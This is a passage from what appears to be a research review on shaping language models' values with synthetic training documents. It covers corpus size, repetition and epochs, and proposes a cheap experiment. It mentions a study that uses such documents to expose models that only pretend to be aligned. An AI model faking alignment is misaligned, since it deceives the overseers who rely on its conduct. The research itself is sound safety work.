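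That corpus is about the size of the small ones in earlier examples, and its effect did not last through a post-training stage hundreds of times shorter than the one Tice and colleagues used. The effect of their synthetic text may have lasted because the text was at least a hundred times larger. But Tice and colleagues also updated all of the model's parameters, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only a small set of added ones.

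### Whether repetition could replace new documents

No published study seems to have varied only the number of epochs on a fixed set of documents about values or character. In the nearest test, Slocum and colleagues cut the number of documents and repeated them more, but they were studying belief in false claims. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated key phrases such as "sentient beings" across documents on different subjects, but they didn't compare this with more varied wording.

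*Propensities Please* (2026) used synthetic documents to try to expose models that only pretend to be aligned. Training usually ran for one epoch on 1,000 documents, about 2 million tokens. The paper found that the exact settings mattered little if the number of tokens per fact and the total change in the model's parameters stayed the same. If this also holds for repeated data, training on a small set ten times might have the same effect as training once on a set ten times larger. But the paper doesn't report varying the number of epochs, and facts are easier for a model to learn than dispositions.

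The missing experiment would be cheap. At the prices Tice and colleagues give, training their finished baseline on another billion tokens costs about $65, and post-training adds a few hundred dollars. A team could keep the last-stage run's budget of 500 million synthetic tokens and use all the documents once, a tenth of them ten times each, or a hundredth of them a hundred times each. The team could make the smaller sets by keeping fewer documents for every scenario, which would test whether exact copies can replace reworded versions, or by keeping fewer scenarios, which would test whether a model can learn good conduct in general from a handful of situations. A larger model would cost more, but the team could also test what it does with email and code.
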